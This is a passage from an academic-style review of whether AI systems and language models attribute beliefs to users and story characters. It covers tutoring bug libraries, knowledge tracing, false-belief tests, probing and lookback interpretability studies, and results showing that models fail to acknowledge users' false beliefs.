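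The liver message has nearly the same structure. The word "so" presents taking paracetamol as a way to avoid acetaminophen, and the attributed belief would be that this works. Pollack also separates a plan that rests on a mistake from one that makes no sense to the listener. If someone who wants to talk to Kathy asks for the number of a hospital she has already left, the listener can see what they believe and why it is wrong. If they ask how to stand on their head instead, the listener can only say "Huh?" A system therefore has to find a belief that would make sense of the user's words before it can correct that belief.

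These formulas pass most of the five tests from the previous section more or less by construction. They identify who holds the belief or intention, keep the user's beliefs separate from the system's own, use different operators for believing and intending, and serve as inputs to a plan. They pass the aspect test only if the logic prevents two names for the same thing from being swapped inside BELIEVE. Logicians usually do this by letting a name refer to different things in different situations the believer considers possible.

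Cohen and Perrault's axioms also describe an unrealistic person, one who draws every conclusion that follows from their beliefs and never holds two that contradict each other. Cohen and Perrault say themselves that the axioms are too strong. A bigger limitation for a chatbot is how little of conversation this work covers. Cohen and Perrault don't discuss how a plan gets put into words, and SPIRIT could infer only a restricted class of plans in one small domain. Systems like these show what a propositional attribution would look like and how it could be useful, but someone had to write the operators by hand.

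### Faulty procedures

Programs for teaching arithmetic took a different approach. Suppose a pupil writes 52 − 37 = 25 instead of 15. The most likely explanation is that the pupil subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column (7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 3 = 2). A pupil who does this will answer 61 − 48 with 27.

Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, wanted a program that would explain why a pupil was making a mistake, not just identify it. Their program broke the correct method down into a network of smaller procedures and attached faulty variants, or "bugs", to some of them. When a bug replaces the correct step, the method still runs but gives wrong answers. The diagnosis is whichever bug or combination of bugs reproduces the pupil's answers. Brown and VanLehn report that this program, BUGGY, and its successor DEBUGGY analysed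 the work of thousands of students. The resulting catalogue has over 100 bugs for subtraction alone. Langley, Wogulis and Ohlsson (1989), in *Rules and Principles in Cognitive Diagnosis*, reproduce a list of the eleven most common, in which "smaller from larger" comes first with a count of 124, nearly twice that of the next.

One wrong answer rarely settles which bug a pupil has. Another on the list is to borrow ten for the right-hand column without taking one off the column to the left. For 52 − 37 this also gives 25, since 12 − 7 = 5 and 5 − 3 = 2. The second problem tells them apart:

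| Procedure | 52 − 37 | 61 − 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 15 | 13 |
| Smaller from larger | 25 | 27 |
| Borrow without decrementing | 25 | 23 |

A bug predicts the particular wrong answers a pupil will give to new problems, which a record of "got it wrong" can't do.

The literature is inconsistent on whether a bug is something the pupil believes. VanLehn, in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, defines bugs as "small, local misconceptions", whereas Langley and colleagues distinguish procedural bugs from misconceptions and propose treating misconceptions as violations of the subject's principles. The distinction matters because the same procedure can go with different beliefs. A pupil who turns 2 − 7 into 7 − 2 might think the two are equal, or might know they differ but have forgotten how to borrow and want to write something down. Ben-Zeev describes pupils doing roughly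 the latter, inventing a procedure to get past a problem they don't know how to solve.

Suppose two pupils answer 52 − 37 with 25, one trusting a faulty method and the other improvising. A bug library gives both the same diagnosis, because it models only their written answers. If the teacher then checks the answer by adding 25 and 37, which makes 62, the pupil who trusted the method should be surprised, and the one who was improvising probably won't be. The program attributes the bug to the pupil and keeps it separate from the correct method, but it doesn't distinguish believing that a method is right from trying it out.

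There is also evidence that many of these errors can be explained without any false content. *Errors in Children's Subtraction* (Young and O'Shea, 1981) models subtraction as a set of rules of the form "if the column looks like this, do that". Simple changes to the set, such as leaving out a rule or adding one from another arithmetical task, account for about two-thirds of the errors that ten-year-olds made in over 1500 problems, not counting slips in basic number facts. If a missing rule explains an error, "doesn't know how to borrow" describes the pupil better than "believes that one never needs to".

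Pupils also switch from one bug to another during a test. VanLehn called these switches bug migrations. They are hard to reconcile with a settled belief about how subtraction works, and may be part of why diagnosis so often failed. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that systems of this kind couldn't diagnose about half of the children they analysed.

### A number for each skill

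Langley and colleagues contrast this sort of modelling with the older tradition of mental testing, which sums people up in scores and treats the scores as stable. Knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson described in 1995 for a tutor that taught programming, keeps the score but lets it change with every answer. For each skill, the tutor stores the probability $m$ that the pupil has mastered it. Pupils who have mastered a skill sometimes slip, with probability $s$, and pupils who haven't sometimes guess right, with probability $g$. After a wrong answer, Bayes' rule gives

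$$m' = \frac{m\,s}{m\,s + (1-m)(1-g)}$$

The pupil may also learn something from the exercise, with probability $\ell$, so the tutor then moves the estimate up:

$$m'' = m' + (1-m')\,\ell$$

If a pupil starts with $m = 0.4$ for borrowing, with $s = 0.1$, $g = 0.2$ and $\ell = 0.1$, a wrong answer could mean that the pupil has mastered borrowing but slipped (0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04), or hasn't mastered it and failed to guess right (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48). The probability of mastery falls to 0.04/0.52, or about 0.08, and the learning step raises it to about 0.17. A right answer would have raised it to 0.75, and the learning step would then have raised it to about 0.78.

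This is useful for deciding when a pupil can move on, and Corbett and Anderson's tutor kept setting exercises until the estimate reached 0.95. But the update is the same whether the pupil answered 61 − 48 with 27, 23 or 900. The estimate is the probability that the pupil has a skill, and having a skill is a user attribute, like age or education. The estimate can't represent what the pupil believes, because it has no place for a proposition. It doesn't measure the pupil's confidence either. If the tutor assigns a probability of 0.17 to the pupil having the skill, the pupil may still be quite sure that the answer is 27.

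### The hidden state of a user

Some current systems extend this idea from one skill to the user's whole state of mind. *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they have been taking a new medication for two weeks. That user could be anxious about side effects, content with how things are going, or close to giving up, and each calls for a different reply. The paper's system, PUMA, assumes that the user has a hidden state, which it can only estimate. It uses a model of how users change to predict the next state from the previous state and the system's last action, then corrects the prediction using the user's next message. Knowledge tracing has much the same structure, with two possible states and right or wrong answers in place of messages.

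PUMA also uses the estimate to choose what to do next. For each possible action $a$ it calculates

$$G(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(q(s_{t+1} \mid o_{t+1}, a))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_{\text{pref}}(o_{t+1})\big]$$

and takes the action with the lowest total. The first term is how unsure the system expects to be about the user's state $s_{t+1}$ after hearing their next message $o_{t+1}$. The second is high when that message is likely to be one that the system would rather not see, such as the user announcing that they have stopped the treatment. A system that is unsure about its user therefore has a reason to ask a question before giving advice. On benchmarks of health counselling and motivational interviewing, Luo and colleagues report better outcomes over long conversations, and more reliable estimates of the user's state.

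Luo and colleagues use the word "belief" throughout their paper, nearly always for the system's belief about the user, which is a probability distribution over the user's possible states. These states cover things like uncertainty, engagement and readiness to act, and the paper specifies that they hold no concrete content. Facts, preferences and goals go into a separate memory, and the component that writes the reply reads both. PUMA could therefore record in one place that the user is uncertain, and in another that they asked about paracetamol, without recording what they are uncertain about.

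### Beliefs written out in English

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Dialogue*, do write down the content of the user's beliefs. They wanted to train assistants on replies from someone who knows what the user is thinking. Ordinary chat logs can't supply these because nobody knows what the users were thinking, so they had GPT-4o-mini play both sides of simulated conversations. Before each user message, the model filled in a "User State Report" with headings for the user's long-term goal, beliefs, values, emotions and short-term intentions, among others. The report also tracks shifts in belief and the evidence that caused them. The model then wrote the user's message from this report and, as an "Oracle" assistant that could read the same report, wrote the reply.

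Wang and colleagues then trained smaller models, the students, on 8,244 examples. Of these, 3,312 were dialogues with the Oracle's replies, and the rest were questions and answers from the same simulations. The students were not given the state reports, so they had to learn to respond as if they had them. The table shows the percentage correct on three of the tests before and after training. In the belief and action tests, a model reads short stories from a set called BigToM and predicts what a character will think or do. It gets credit for a story only if it answers correctly for both versions, the one where the character sees a crucial change and the one where they miss it.

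| Model | Following a user's preferences | Predicting beliefs | Predicting actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.4 → 56.8 | 31.0 → 44.0 | 23.5 → 31.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 → 65.4 | 18.5 → 43.3 | 39.5 → 57.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 52.5 → 79.1 | 30.2 → 22.0 | 59.2 → 52.2 |

(These are small models. GPT-5-mini, without the training, scored 93.5 on beliefs and 88.0 on actions.)

All three models got much better at respecting preferences, but OLMo got worse at predicting what people believe and do. A model can therefore learn to tailor its replies without getting better at reasoning about beliefs, so good personalization is poor evidence that it attributes beliefs. Even for Llama, it isn't clear that the Oracle's informed replies caused most of the improvement. Training on the dialogues alone raised Llama's average on theory-of-mind tests from 40.5 to 46.3, while training on the questions and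 answers alone raised it to 52.3. The comparison is rough because there were more questions than dialogues.

Wang and colleagues didn't test the effect of removing any single field, so we also don't know what the "Beliefs" heading contributed. In one of their sample conversations, a bar owner wants to get back in touch with his sister, and the assistant suggests taking her out for a burger and being as genuine with her as he is with his regulars. Those details come from his background, and an assistant could add them without knowing what he believes.

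The training method doesn't require the student to represent beliefs either. Wang and colleagues show that an ideal student would match the Oracle's replies averaged over all the states that fit the visible conversation:

$$\bar{q}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\,q(y \mid x, s)\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is what the student sees, $s$ the hidden report and $y$ the reply. Suppose the liver message appeared in many simulations, the user thought the drugs were different in 70% of them, according to the report, and the Oracle corrected exactly those users. The ideal student would correct the user 70% of the time. It might do so by estimating what the user believes, or it might have learned to link messages like this one directly to corrections. The objective rewards both equally, and Wang and colleagues say that it doesn't require any particular internal representation.

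### What a written belief depends on

The Oracle is a more promising case than its students, since it is given the belief. A line such as "The user believes that paracetamol is a different drug from acetaminophen" has a holder, an attitude and a content that may be false, and it keeps the drug's two names distinct. Such lines can also express contradictory beliefs, which Cohen and Perrault's axioms rule out. The simulator's instructions allow for contradictions within the user's state, and a report can state that two of the user's beliefs conflict.

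Still, the sentence has these features because English does. A doctor may write in a patient's notes that the patient thinks the tablets caused her rash. The note helps the next doctor only if that doctor reads it as the patient's opinion and not as a diagnosis. Pollack's system included both the formula and the rules for using it, so anyone could check what BEL did. The effect of a written report depends entirely on the model that reads it. That model might treat "paracetamol is a different drug" as one more piece of information about paracetamol and become more likely to repeat the error. This is a realistic worry, because Shapira and colleagues found that false claims in a prompt easily sway models.

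So the written belief passes the tests, but whether the system passes them depends on how the model uses what is written. This is easier to investigate than the original question, because researchers can edit a sentence far more precisely than they can edit activations. They could change "the user believes" to "the user's mother believes" or "the user wonders whether", or swap one drug name for the other, and see whether the replies change to suit. They could also delete the line and check that the model's answer to a neutral question about the drugs stays the same. A model that passed all of these checks would be using the line as a belief attribution, and an interpretationist could credit the attribution to the report and the model together.

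The subtraction bugs suggest a similar check for a chatbot that tutors. Shown 52 − 37 = 25, a model may well write "You took the smaller digit from the larger". To test whether this is more than a stock remark, one can ask the model what the pupil will answer for 61 − 48. It should give 27, which follows from its diagnosis, rather than the correct answer, 13, which it can easily calculate. A more careful tutor would notice that 25 fits two bugs and set 61 − 48 before making a diagnosis. The pupil's answer would still show only which procedure they used. To learn whether they believe in it, the tutor would have to ask another question, such as whether 2 − 7 and 7 − 2 are the same.

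## Do models follow who believes what in a story?

Stories are convenient for testing whether language models track beliefs, because whoever writes a story decides what each character sees, and therefore what each should believe. A tutor, by contrast, has to guess what a real pupil believes and may never find out whether the guess was right. Many of the story tests copy the false-belief test that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner described for children in 1983.

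Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, wrote a set of these stories for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. In one of them, Sean puts his book in a box and picks up a sweater from a basket. Anna comes in. While Sean is in the kitchen, Anna moves the book to the basket. Sean comes back and wants to read. The story ends with an unfinished sentence, either "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the", and the model or a human participant supplies the next word.

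The right word is "box". In a matching version, Sean watches Anna move the book before he leaves, and the right word is "basket". Both versions are necessary, because a model that always named the first hiding place would seem very good at tracking false beliefs if tested only on the first version.

Of the five tests, this story mainly covers independence from truth. The book is in the basket, so a model that answers from the facts alone gets it wrong. Asking about Anna too would test whether the model tracks who holds the belief (the holder test), because she knows where the book is. The ending in which Sean goes to get the book partly tests use, but only for the one action the story sets up. The story hardly tests attitude, because the answer would be the same if Sean were only guessing. It doesn't test aspect at all, because Sean and Anna know the book in the same way. Someone who tracked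 only registrations, meaning where each person last encountered an object, would also answer "box".

### The dispute up to 2024

Trott and colleagues wrote 12 stories in 16 versions each. They varied whether the character sees an object being moved, which ending the story has, and which location comes first and last in the text. Every passage mentions each location twice, so counting mentions doesn't help. GPT-3 gave the right location the higher probability in 74.5% of passages, while people got 82.7% right.

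The human figure leaves out 513 of the 1,156 participants, who had failed a check on where the object was at the start and the end. Among all participants who named one of the two locations, accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. Trott and colleagues trust the higher figure because most of the wrong answers to the check named neither location, which suggests those people weren't paying attention. They also found that whether the character had seen the move helped predict people's answers even after controlling for GPT-3's probabilities, so what GPT-3 had learned from text didn't fully account for those answers.

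In early 2023 Michal Kosinski argued that theory of mind "may have spontaneously emerged" in language models. In the version of the paper he published in 2024, GPT-4 solved 75% of 40 stories, where a story counted as solved only if the model got all eight of its variants right. Tomer Ullman replied to the early version with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In one of Kosinski's stories, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", so she should expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that she could see the popcorn, but the model he tested, a successor of GPT-3, still predicted that she would expect chocolate.

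In 2024, Natalie Shapira, Mosh Levy and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of tests in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* They argued that models rely on shallow cues and fail when a test removes them. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around him.

The GPT-3 study had already found one such cue. GPT-3 leaned towards the book's old location when the last sentence said that Sean "thinks", and towards its real location when it said that he "goes to get" the book. People often write "he thinks" when they doubt what he thinks, so a model can learn to predict a false statement after those words. A model relying only on that pattern would answer correctly when Sean is mistaken but incorrectly when he is right.

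Ullman's result is harder to interpret. The model may have learned a rule about wording, that characters believe labels. Or it may have failed to infer that the character could see through the bag, and then correctly attributed the belief of someone who couldn't. One could distinguish these explanations by asking the model whether she can see the popcorn. If it answers that she can but still predicts that she expects chocolate, the error is in how it attributes beliefs.

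### What larger studies have found since

Most of this dispute concerned a few closed models, which outsiders can't inspect and companies later withdraw. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the same 192 passages to 41 models whose weights anyone can download. The models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. They tested whether the relative probability each model assigned to the two locations changed with what the character had seen.

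The probabilities shifted for 14 of the 41 models (34%), always in the right direction. This measure is lenient because a model's probabilities can shift the right way without making the right word the more likely one. Average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best models reached 74.5%, the same as GPT-3. A tenfold increase in a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) went with a gain of about 8 percentage points. Seven larger models that Trott and colleagues tested separately all showed the shift, but their accuracy ranged only from 57.8% to 73.4%. Phrasing the last sentence as a question didn't help the best models.

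The larger sample also shows which parts of human behaviour a model might learn from text alone. Like GPT-3, people were more likely to give the old location after "thinks", and the size of this effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. What the character had seen affected people's answers much more than any model's. Trott and colleagues suggest that a word like "thinks" may hint that a belief is false, which a model can learn from how people use the word, whereas working out what Sean knows may require representing the situation.

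How much the gap between models and people matters depends on the purpose of the test. In a 2025 review, Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman argue that researchers disagree about theory of mind in language models partly because they haven't settled whether a model should match people's behaviour or the computations that produce it. They also note that a test can require abilities other than reasoning about minds. In the story about Sean, for example, a reader also has to remember where the book went. A model could therefore fail for reasons unrelated to belief, or get a perfect score using computations that no person uses.

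None of the models in these two studies is close to the current frontier. Stronger models do better on simple stories, as GPT-5-mini did in Wang and colleagues' test. The low scores here are therefore a poor guide to the best models of 2026, though they are more informative about open models whose internals researchers can examine.

People can change their minds during a conversation, a difficulty that the stories leave out. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) built a test of this, called DToM-Track, in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*. In one example, Alex assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings until Ben, the manager, tells him that it needs 24 hours' notice. The test questions cover what Alex believed before the change, what he believes after it, and when he changed his mind.

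To make the conversations, Nguyen and colleagues had a Llama model play both speakers. Before each line it wrote down the speaker's thought, which the other speaker couldn't see, and at planned points it had the speaker change their mind. Six models then answered 5,794 multiple-choice questions with four options each:

| Question | Average accuracy | Llama 3.3-70B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
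| When did the change happen? | 67.5% | 76.1% | 47.2% |
| State of mind after the change | 63.9% | 71.3% | 57.9% |
| State of mind before the change | 27.7% | 40.9% | 12.1% |
| False beliefs | 44.7% | 59.2% | 35.6% |

On questions about the person's earlier state of mind, the models did little better than the 25% they would get by guessing. The smaller Llama model scored well below 25%, so it must have favored a wrong answer. The most likely one is the person's new view, which was one of the options in the example about Alex.

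This is what one would expect from a registration, which holds only the most recent encounter. But Nguyen and colleagues explain it by memory. Recent information can also interfere with people's memory of earlier information, and that doesn't show that they can't attribute beliefs. A useful control would have asked about ordinary facts that change during a conversation, such as which table the restaurant had set aside. If models forget old facts as readily as old beliefs, the problem isn't specific to mental states. The study is also limited because only a fifth of its questions concern beliefs (the rest concern intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge), it had no human comparison, and language models both wrote and checked the material.

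The result still matters for chatbots. If Alex asks, "Why did you say I'd got it wrong?", a good answer depends on what he believed before the correction.

### Decoding a character's belief

A model can answer correctly by using a shortcut, so several groups have looked for the character's belief inside the model. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, trained probes on Mistral-7B, a small open model, with stories from BigToM, which Wang and colleagues also used. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, which a coworker then swaps for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other.

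They followed each version with a sentence, either "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" or the same sentence with oat milk. They saved the output of every attention head at the last token and trained two probes on each head. One predicted whether the sentence was true in the story, and the other whether Noor would think it true. Noor's belief matches the truth in only one of the two versions, so a probe that detected only truth would do no better than chance on Noor's belief. This avoids the flaw in the imaginary drug probe, where every mistaken user had also written something false.

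Many heads carried information about whether the sentence was true. The probe found nothing about Noor's belief in most heads, but it predicted that belief with over 80% accuracy from a group of heads in the middle layers. The information about truth concerns what is true in the story, which a model can track without any view about real pitchers, though Zhu and colleagues describe it as the model's own belief.

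They then steered the heads while the models answered questions about what characters believe. The table gives the percentage correct for Mistral-7B and for DeepSeek-7B, another small model. "Both" means the model answered correctly for both versions of the story.

| Push | Mistral: true belief | Mistral: false belief | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: true belief | DeepSeek: false belief | DeepSeek: both |
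|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Towards "the character believes it" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Away from "it is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Towards "the character believes it and it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The last row shows the main result. In Mistral, this push doubled accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it by 10 points on true ones, so the share of stories with both answers right rose from 31% to 58%. In DeepSeek, the same kind of push raised one score and lowered the other, but the share with both right barely changed. That looks more like a greater tendency to choose the false option than better reasoning about the character.

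The third row is equally relevant to whether the model uses this information, because the direction that best predicted the character's belief on its own had almost no effect when Zhu and colleagues pushed along it. They suggest that the much stronger signal for truth may have masked its effect. The probe may also have found information that the model doesn't use in this form.

Some evidence suggests that the combined direction is more general. When Zhu and colleagues applied the direction they had found with belief questions while Mistral predicted what characters would do, Mistral got both answers right in 33% of stories, up from 26%. But they probed only the main character of each story, so a head that records "this matches what was in the pitcher before the unseen swap" would pass their test without recording that the belief is Noor's.

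### The lookback mechanism

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how a model connects a belief to its holder. To trace the whole computation from story to answer, they needed stories simple enough to vary one word at a time. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. If asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model should answer "coffee". If asked what Bob believes the cup contains, it should answer "unknown", because nothing in the story lets him see into it.

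They studied three models and report most of their results for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. According to their account, that model answers the question about Carla in four steps:

1. It gives each character, container and drink a tag for its order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer each get the tag "first" of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee each get "second".
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the tags for Carla and the cup next to the coffee's own tag. This binds the three together.
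3. The question brings the tags for Carla and the cup to the last token before the answer. Attention heads look back for the drink that has the same two tags stored with it, and fetch that drink's tag, "second drink".
4. The heads look back again, this time for the drink with that tag, and fetch the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. The model makes two copies of a tag, storing one with the information it may need and the other where a question might require that information. This suits a system that processes text from left to right, because it must process the story before it has seen the question.

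The evidence comes from activation patching. The researchers run the model on two prompts, copy the activations at one token and layer from the second run into the first, and see how the answer changes. In one experiment, the second story puts Carla and her cup first and fills the cup with tea. The researchers copied the last token's activations from this run into the run on the original story. When they copied them after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so the activations already encoded the word itself by then. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer".

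The four steps predict the answer "beer", even though it is wrong for both prompts and beer need not appear in the second story. Carla's drink comes first in the second story, so at those layers the last token carries the tag "first drink". In the original story, the first drink is the beer. A model that simply carried the drink's name forward would not be expected to answer "beer".

Another experiment tested the binding, using a second story with the same two sentences in reverse order. The researchers replaced the activations at "beer" and "coffee" with those at the same words in the other run, so each word kept its meaning and changed only its tags. Doing this between layers 33 and 38 was enough to make the model assign the beer to Carla.

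### When one character watches another

Some of the stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions but that she can't observe his. In these stories, Bob should believe that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with one more lookback. It creates a tag for the sentence about who can see whom, leaves one copy there, and carries another to the question. When the two copies match, the model retrieves something from that sentence that lets it answer the question about Bob's belief.

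To test this, they took a story in which Bob can't see Carla, patched in activations from one in which he can, and checked whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to "coffee". Patching the sentence about who sees whom worked between layers 10 and 23. Patching the question and answer worked only after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither patch worked alone, but both together did. That is what one would expect if the model matches two copies of a tag between layers 24 and 31, since changing only one copy would prevent a match.

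What the model retrieves is less certain. When the researchers blocked the sentence about who sees whom from using earlier parts of the story, the effect weakened. They think this suggests that the sentence passes on Carla's tag, though they call this speculation. If they are right, the model may have no separate entry for what Bob believes about the cup and would answer the question about Bob by looking up Carla's entry.

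That shortcut would work only while Bob and Carla held the same belief. Suppose Bob watches Carla pour the coffee, then leaves, and Carla replaces the coffee with tea. A model that used Carla's entry to answer for Bob might say he believes the cup contains tea. The stories never include such a case, because the sentence about who can see whom applies throughout.

### Belief or registration?

The lookback experiments give the best evidence so far on whether models track who holds a belief. The entry for the coffee is tied to Carla, and researchers can change tags to make the model answer as if the entry belonged to someone else. The stored information also helps produce the answer, which a probe alone can't show. The evidence on the remaining tests is weaker.

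The experiments barely test whether models track beliefs independently of the truth. In the main set of stories, every character either knows what is in a container or has no idea. Bob, for example, never believes that the cup contains beer when it contains coffee. A model could therefore answer every question by tracking the facts and who knows each one. Prakash and colleagues repeated some of their patching experiments on BigToM, which includes false beliefs, and found signs of the same tags. They call this evidence preliminary because BigToM's stories are too irregular for them to repeat every experiment.

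The prompt also gives much of the theory away. It tells the model that a character forms a belief only by acting or by observing someone act, and that the answer is otherwise "unknown". That is close to Butterfill and Apperly's definition of registering an object. A model that followed the instructions to the letter would be tracking registrations, whatever the question called them. The help seems to make a difference. Llama-3-70B-Instruct got 95% of these questions right when neither character could see the other, and 92% when the story said who could see whom. On the passages about Sean and the like, which come without instructions, the 41-model study gives the same model 73.4%. (The tests also differ in format, so the instructions may explain only part of the gap.)

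The four steps also contain nothing that represents believing, as opposed to hoping or supposing. They bind a person, a container and a drink. Earlier research found similar tags in models that only had to remember which things go together, and Prakash and colleagues expect lookbacks to matter for reasoning in general. A general process for keeping track of things might produce what looks like mindreading, which fits Heyes's notion of submentalizing.

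One could test this by replacing the character with something that has no mind. Suppose a camera photographs the cup while it holds coffee, and Carla then refills it with tea. The photograph is now out of date, as Noor's belief is. If the model used the same states to say what the photograph shows and what an absent colleague believes, those states would represent outdated records in general, and the model would need something else to mark one of those records as a belief.

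Another way to separate belief from registration is to give characters beliefs they didn't get by acting or watching. Carla might tell Bob that there is a bottle of gin in the cupboard, when there has never been one. Bob can believe in the gin, but he can't register it, because he can't have encountered it. The best test would be one of aspect, which a model can't pass just by keeping a record of registrations.

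### Tests of aspect

No published study seems to have tested whether current language models account for aspect when attributing beliefs to story characters. Two older studies take different approaches to closely related questions.

*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested whether GPT-2-XL and BERT-large encode when a name can be swapped for a description of the same thing without changing a sentence's meaning. "He speaks Lao" means the same as "He speaks the official language of Laos". But "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" can differ in meaning from "She wants to meet the first person in space", because she may not know that they are the same person. The sentence pairs used only names and descriptions that the model being tested could connect.

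A probe on the models' activations distinguished the two kinds of pair perfectly, but it could do this just by detecting a verb such as "wants". When every sentence contained both kinds of verb, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", the probe could succeed only by identifying which verb governed the name. Its accuracy fell to about chance, at 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT-large. Both models are tiny and very old by today's standards, and the failure of one kind of probe doesn't show that the information was missing. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* used isolated sentences, with no context to establish what "she" knows about Gagarin.

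Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Ambiguous Definite Descriptions*, tested the same kind of ambiguity with dates in place of beliefs. If someone said "In 2010, the pope was a native speaker of German" while Francis was pope, the sentence could be about Benedict, who was pope in 2010, or about Francis. The prompt supplied the facts needed to rule out one reading. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it chose the correct reading 83.2% of the time. It was right in 99% of the cases where the description referred to whoever held the role at the earlier date, but in only 67% of those where it referred to the present holder. Without step-by-step reasoning, it was right in 20% of the present-holder cases.

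GPT-4 tended to miss the reading that corresponds to the one on which Ralph believes *of* Ortcutt, whatever anyone calls him, that he is a spy. Schouten and colleagues mention "believes that" as another phrase that would create the ambiguity, but they didn't test it. If the same preference held for beliefs, a model would tend to treat a person's names for a thing as not interchangeable, even where it shouldn't, and this tendency would help it with our user's message for the wrong reason.

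A proper test would have to catch this, and a short story could do it. Bob and Carla run a pharmacy. Bob tells a customer that they have paracetamol but are out of acetaminophen. Once he is out of earshot, Carla tells the customer that these are the same drug. Later Bob fills a plain jar with paracetamol while Carla watches. Three ways of keeping track of this story give three sets of answers:

| What the model tracks | Does the jar contain acetaminophen? | Does Carla think it does? | Does Bob think it does? |
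|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's relation to the drug | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The words in the story | No | No | No |
| What each person believes | Yes | Yes | No |

Only a model that tracks beliefs should treat Bob and Carla differently, because both saw the same tablets go into the same jar. Such a model should also predict that if a customer asks for acetaminophen, Carla will reach for the jar and Bob will apologise. In a second version, Bob overhears Carla's remark, and the model's answers about him should all change. Swapping the names would check that the model isn't always treating Bob as the one who is wrong.

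The lookback mechanism as it stands wouldn't be enough for this story, because it would fetch the word "paracetamol" for both Bob and Carla. To get from that word to "acetaminophen" for Carla but not for Bob, the model would need another step that uses what each of them knows about the names. Researchers could look for that step by patching activations from the version in which Bob overhears Carla into the one in which he doesn't. If the model attributes beliefs, patching at some location should change its answers about Bob but not its answers about Carla or the jar.

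### From a character to the user

Every step is harder with a user than with Bob. The question repeats Bob's name, so attention can match the two mentions, whereas a user usually appears only as "I" and often isn't mentioned at all. The story also says what Bob saw and did, but a chatbot rarely learns what its user has seen and has to infer the belief from what they say or do.

One version of the BigToM test resembles this. It leaves out whether Noor saw the swap, and the model has to infer what she believes from what she does next. In the results that Zhu and colleagues list, GPT-4 chose correctly between two options in 98% of false-belief stories when the story said what the character had seen, but in only 53% when the story described just the character's behaviour. GPT-4 is an old model now, but the drop shows that much of its success depended on being told what the character had seen.

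A story's text also determines what is true in it, such as that the cup contains coffee, and nobody in the conversation disputes this. When a user writes that they avoid acetaminophen and so take paracetamol, theirs is the only text on the subject, and the model has to know from training that the two are the same drug. To attribute the mistake, the model must keep that fact separate from the claim of the user it is answering. Finally, every test here uses direct questions about what somebody thinks. A user with a liver complaint is more likely to ask how many tablets they can take, and a model that could state what the user believes might never use that ability.

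## Can models keep a user's belief apart from the truth?

Suppose a user writes, "I believe that paracetamol and acetaminophen are different drugs. Do I believe that paracetamol and acetaminophen are different drugs?" The two names refer to the same drug, but the correct answer is yes because the user has just stated the belief. Many models still answer no.

Questions like this come from KaBLE, the Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation, which Suzgun, Gur and colleagues introduced in *Belief in the Machine* (2024). They began with 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, such as history and medicine, half of them true and half altered versions with a key detail wrong. Each sentence goes into 13 tasks, for a total of 13,000 questions. Some tasks ask only whether the sentence is true. Others present it as a belief of the user, as above, or of James or Mary, and then ask whether that person believes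 it.

In November 2025 Suzgun and colleagues published results for 24 models in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. GPT-4o confirmed 98.2% of users' true beliefs but only 64.4% of their false ones, according to Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief*. DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, confirmed over 90% of true beliefs but only 14.4% of false ones. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the publisher's press release from Nature Asia, reports that models released since GPT-4o came out in May 2024 were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely.

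When the belief was James's or Mary's, the newer models were only 1.6% less accurate on false beliefs than on true ones, compared with 15.5% for the older models. The newer models confirmed that a person held a false belief 95% of the time when that person was someone else and 62.6% of the time when it was the user.

Ignorance of the facts can't explain this, because the newer models were right 91.5% of the time when asked simply whether a false sentence was true. A model that didn't know the sentence was false would have less reason to deny that the user believes it, so the model's knowledge probably causes the error.

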